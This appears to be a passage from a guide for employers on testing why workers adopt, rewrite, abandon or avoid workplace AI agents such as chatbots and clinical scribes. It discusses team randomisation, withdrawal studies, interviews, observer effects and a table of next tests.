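Trials that randomise individuals can give misleading results when people work together. Suppose an agent saves a consultant 20 minutes a day but makes her emails longer, so four colleagues each spend five more minutes a day reading them. The firm saves no time overall. But if the colleagues are in the comparison group, the trial will show the consultant working 20 minutes less than before and each colleague working five minutes more, so the agent will seem to save 25 minutes.

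In the Copilot trial, only about 12% of the typical worker's close colleagues had access, so we can learn little from it about what happens when a whole office uses the tool. An employer can deal with both problems by randomising whole teams that seldom work together. This takes more people, because ten teams of 20 provide much less independent evidence than 200 people who work separately.

If a firm cannot randomise, it can introduce a change in different offices at different times. Gong and colleagues studied the lower query quota at the Chinese medical-device company this way. They compared each employee with the same person in other months and allowed for changes that affected the whole company. The method assumes that, without the lower quota, use and sales would have followed the same trend in the branches that switched as in the rest. The researchers found that branches that switched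 and branches that never did had similar staff and earlier use, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not prove it.

### Taking the agent away for a while

Temporarily withdrawing an agent shows what people do without it. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users of AI chatbots in South Korea, six of them students, to stop using them for four working days. The participants wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

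Participants missed the chatbots. They underestimated how long tasks would take, put some off until the study ended, and accepted lower standards in others. One student stopped trying to write perfect English in emails to her professor. But participants said they understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own. All ten thought that using chatbots had held back their skills, including a junior developer who described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

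People may miss a tool because it was useful or because they have lost practice at working without it. We can't distinguish these reasons by taking the tool away, since that doesn't show how people would perform if they had never had it. An employer should also measure the work itself, which this small study did not do.

Withdrawing the agent can make it seem more useful than it is if workers postpone tasks until it returns. Suppose a consultant who normally finishes ten reports a week finishes six in a week without the agent and 13 the week after, because she saved some until it came back. Her output is four reports below normal in the first week, but only one below normal over the two weeks. A very short withdrawal may also exaggerate the loss because people have no time to relearn the old method.

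The people who depend most on a tool may refuse to join a test that takes it away, as happened when METR tried to recruit developers to do half their work without AI. A student in the Korean study said she would not have joined in a week when she had a coding assignment. Employers can reduce this problem by withdrawing the agent for single tasks or days chosen at random, and by paying people for the extra time. They should also record who refuses and for which tasks.

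Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 let researchers study the loss of an AI tool without relying on volunteers. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of software developers' output after the ban, though they closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests that a project tracks). The study covered only the immediate aftermath, and developers could still use other AI tools. If an employer withdraws an official agent, staff may likewise switch to personal chatbots, and the test would then compare two AI tools instead of work with and without AI.

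### Talking to people who quit or never started

Interviews can reveal explanations that the other tests were not designed to detect. Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, interviewed 25 physicians at the University of California, Davis, about an optional scribe. They chose physicians with different habits. Nine used the scribe for more than ten notes a week, nine used it for one to ten, and seven had never used it. Two of the researchers held leadership roles in digital health, which might have made them favour the scribe or made physicians reluctant to criticise it. The team therefore chose an interviewer who had no such role and did not know the physicians.

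Several physicians disliked how the scribe organised its notes. One gave it back because it "definitely slowed me down". Another learned to announce each topic aloud during the visit, such as the patient's diabetes, so that the scribe would start a new paragraph. Whether this fault made someone quit depended partly on how willing they were to work around it. Others saw that the tool might improve but didn't want to spend their own time helping the vendor.

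The background data suggest that some people may not have used the scribe because they had fewer chances to use it and less reason to learn how, an explanation they might not think to mention. Six of the nine frequent users worked mostly in outpatient clinics, where the scribe was available, while all seven who had never used it split their time about equally between clinics and hospital wards. With so few people, the pattern could be due to chance, but an employer could easily check it across a whole workforce.

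Interviewers should also watch people work, since the hospital studies showed that staff do not always notice or admit to workarounds. Someone who stopped using the agent because it was slow could try it again on a real report while an observer times each step. If the agent is now fast, the employer may only need to tell people that it has improved. If it still takes longer than writing by hand, the complaint was justified.

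When people can choose among several similar tools, it helps to check which ones they left. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, a survey of general practitioners, respondents had used 34 different scribes. The most popular, Heidi Health, accounted for 53% of current users and 59% of past users, and the next, Accurx Scribe, for 32% and 27%. Each scribe's share of past users is close to its share of current users, so there is little sign that people were abandoning one much faster than the other. That would fit a problem common to scribes in general, or reasons related to the doctors and their work.

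### When people know someone is keeping score

Any of these tests can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Quotas can increase use, but being watched can reduce it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to sort images with suggestions from an AI system. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who was invited back for twice the pay. Almog randomly varied whether the evaluator saw only each worker's accuracy or also how often the worker had changed an answer to match the AI.

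When the evaluator could see their reliance on AI, workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They had been told that the evaluator would judge how accurately they were likely to do the same task with AI, so they had little to gain from looking independent. Their fear of looking reliant on AI was still reasonable, because when Almog later had returning workers rate each other, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

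If an employer runs an audit openly and names the people who overrode correct outputs, overrides might fall even if neither the agent nor people's judgement has improved. It is better to keep individual results from managers and tell staff so beforehand. Both groups in a trial also need the same degree of privacy, or the trial will mix the effect of the agent with the effect of being watched.

### Choosing the next test

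An employer rarely needs to run all five tests, because the pattern of use already makes some explanations less likely. But summary scores can hide that pattern. In Young's simulations, two groups of workers both had an adoption score of 49.9 out of 100. One group used the agent only in shallow ways but succeeded in 69.6% of tasks, while the other attempted longer work and succeeded in only 34.5%. The first group may need a better way to fit the agent into its work, and the second may need training or a better agent.

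To check for heavy rewriting, the employer should measure both how much of the agent's output workers change and how long the finished work takes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures from a pilot with 79 volunteers in Hawaii. Clinicians reported changing less than a quarter of the text in 84% of the notes they rated, and frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. The pilot had no comparison group, so something other than the scribe could have caused the reduction in time.

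The table gives a starting point for common patterns:

| Pattern | Explanations it leaves open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High use with heavy rewriting | The drafts are poor; they are useful starting points; people want the work to feel like theirs; managers expect use | Blind audit of drafts and finished versions, with the total time for each |
| High use with almost no changes | The output is good; people have stopped checking; the agent flatters them | Blind audit of accepted outputs |
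| Quitting after a trial | The agent has real faults; a few early mistakes put people off; they had too little training or unsuitable work | Interview people who quit and watch them try again, then encourage a random half to return |
| Never starting | People do not know about the agent; they cannot get access; they object to it; it does not suit their work | Confirm that everyone has access and knows about it, then interview those who still have not started |
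| Use of a rival tool | The rival is better; it is more familiar or more flattering; people want to avoid monitoring | Offer both tools with equal privacy, assign them at random for some tasks, and audit the results blind |
| Falling use while work continues | The agent now runs on a schedule; people have abandoned it; the work has changed | Check which finished work still comes from the agent, then withdraw it briefly |
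| Use just above a target | People find the agent useful; they are filling a quota | Remove the target and see which real work people still give the agent |
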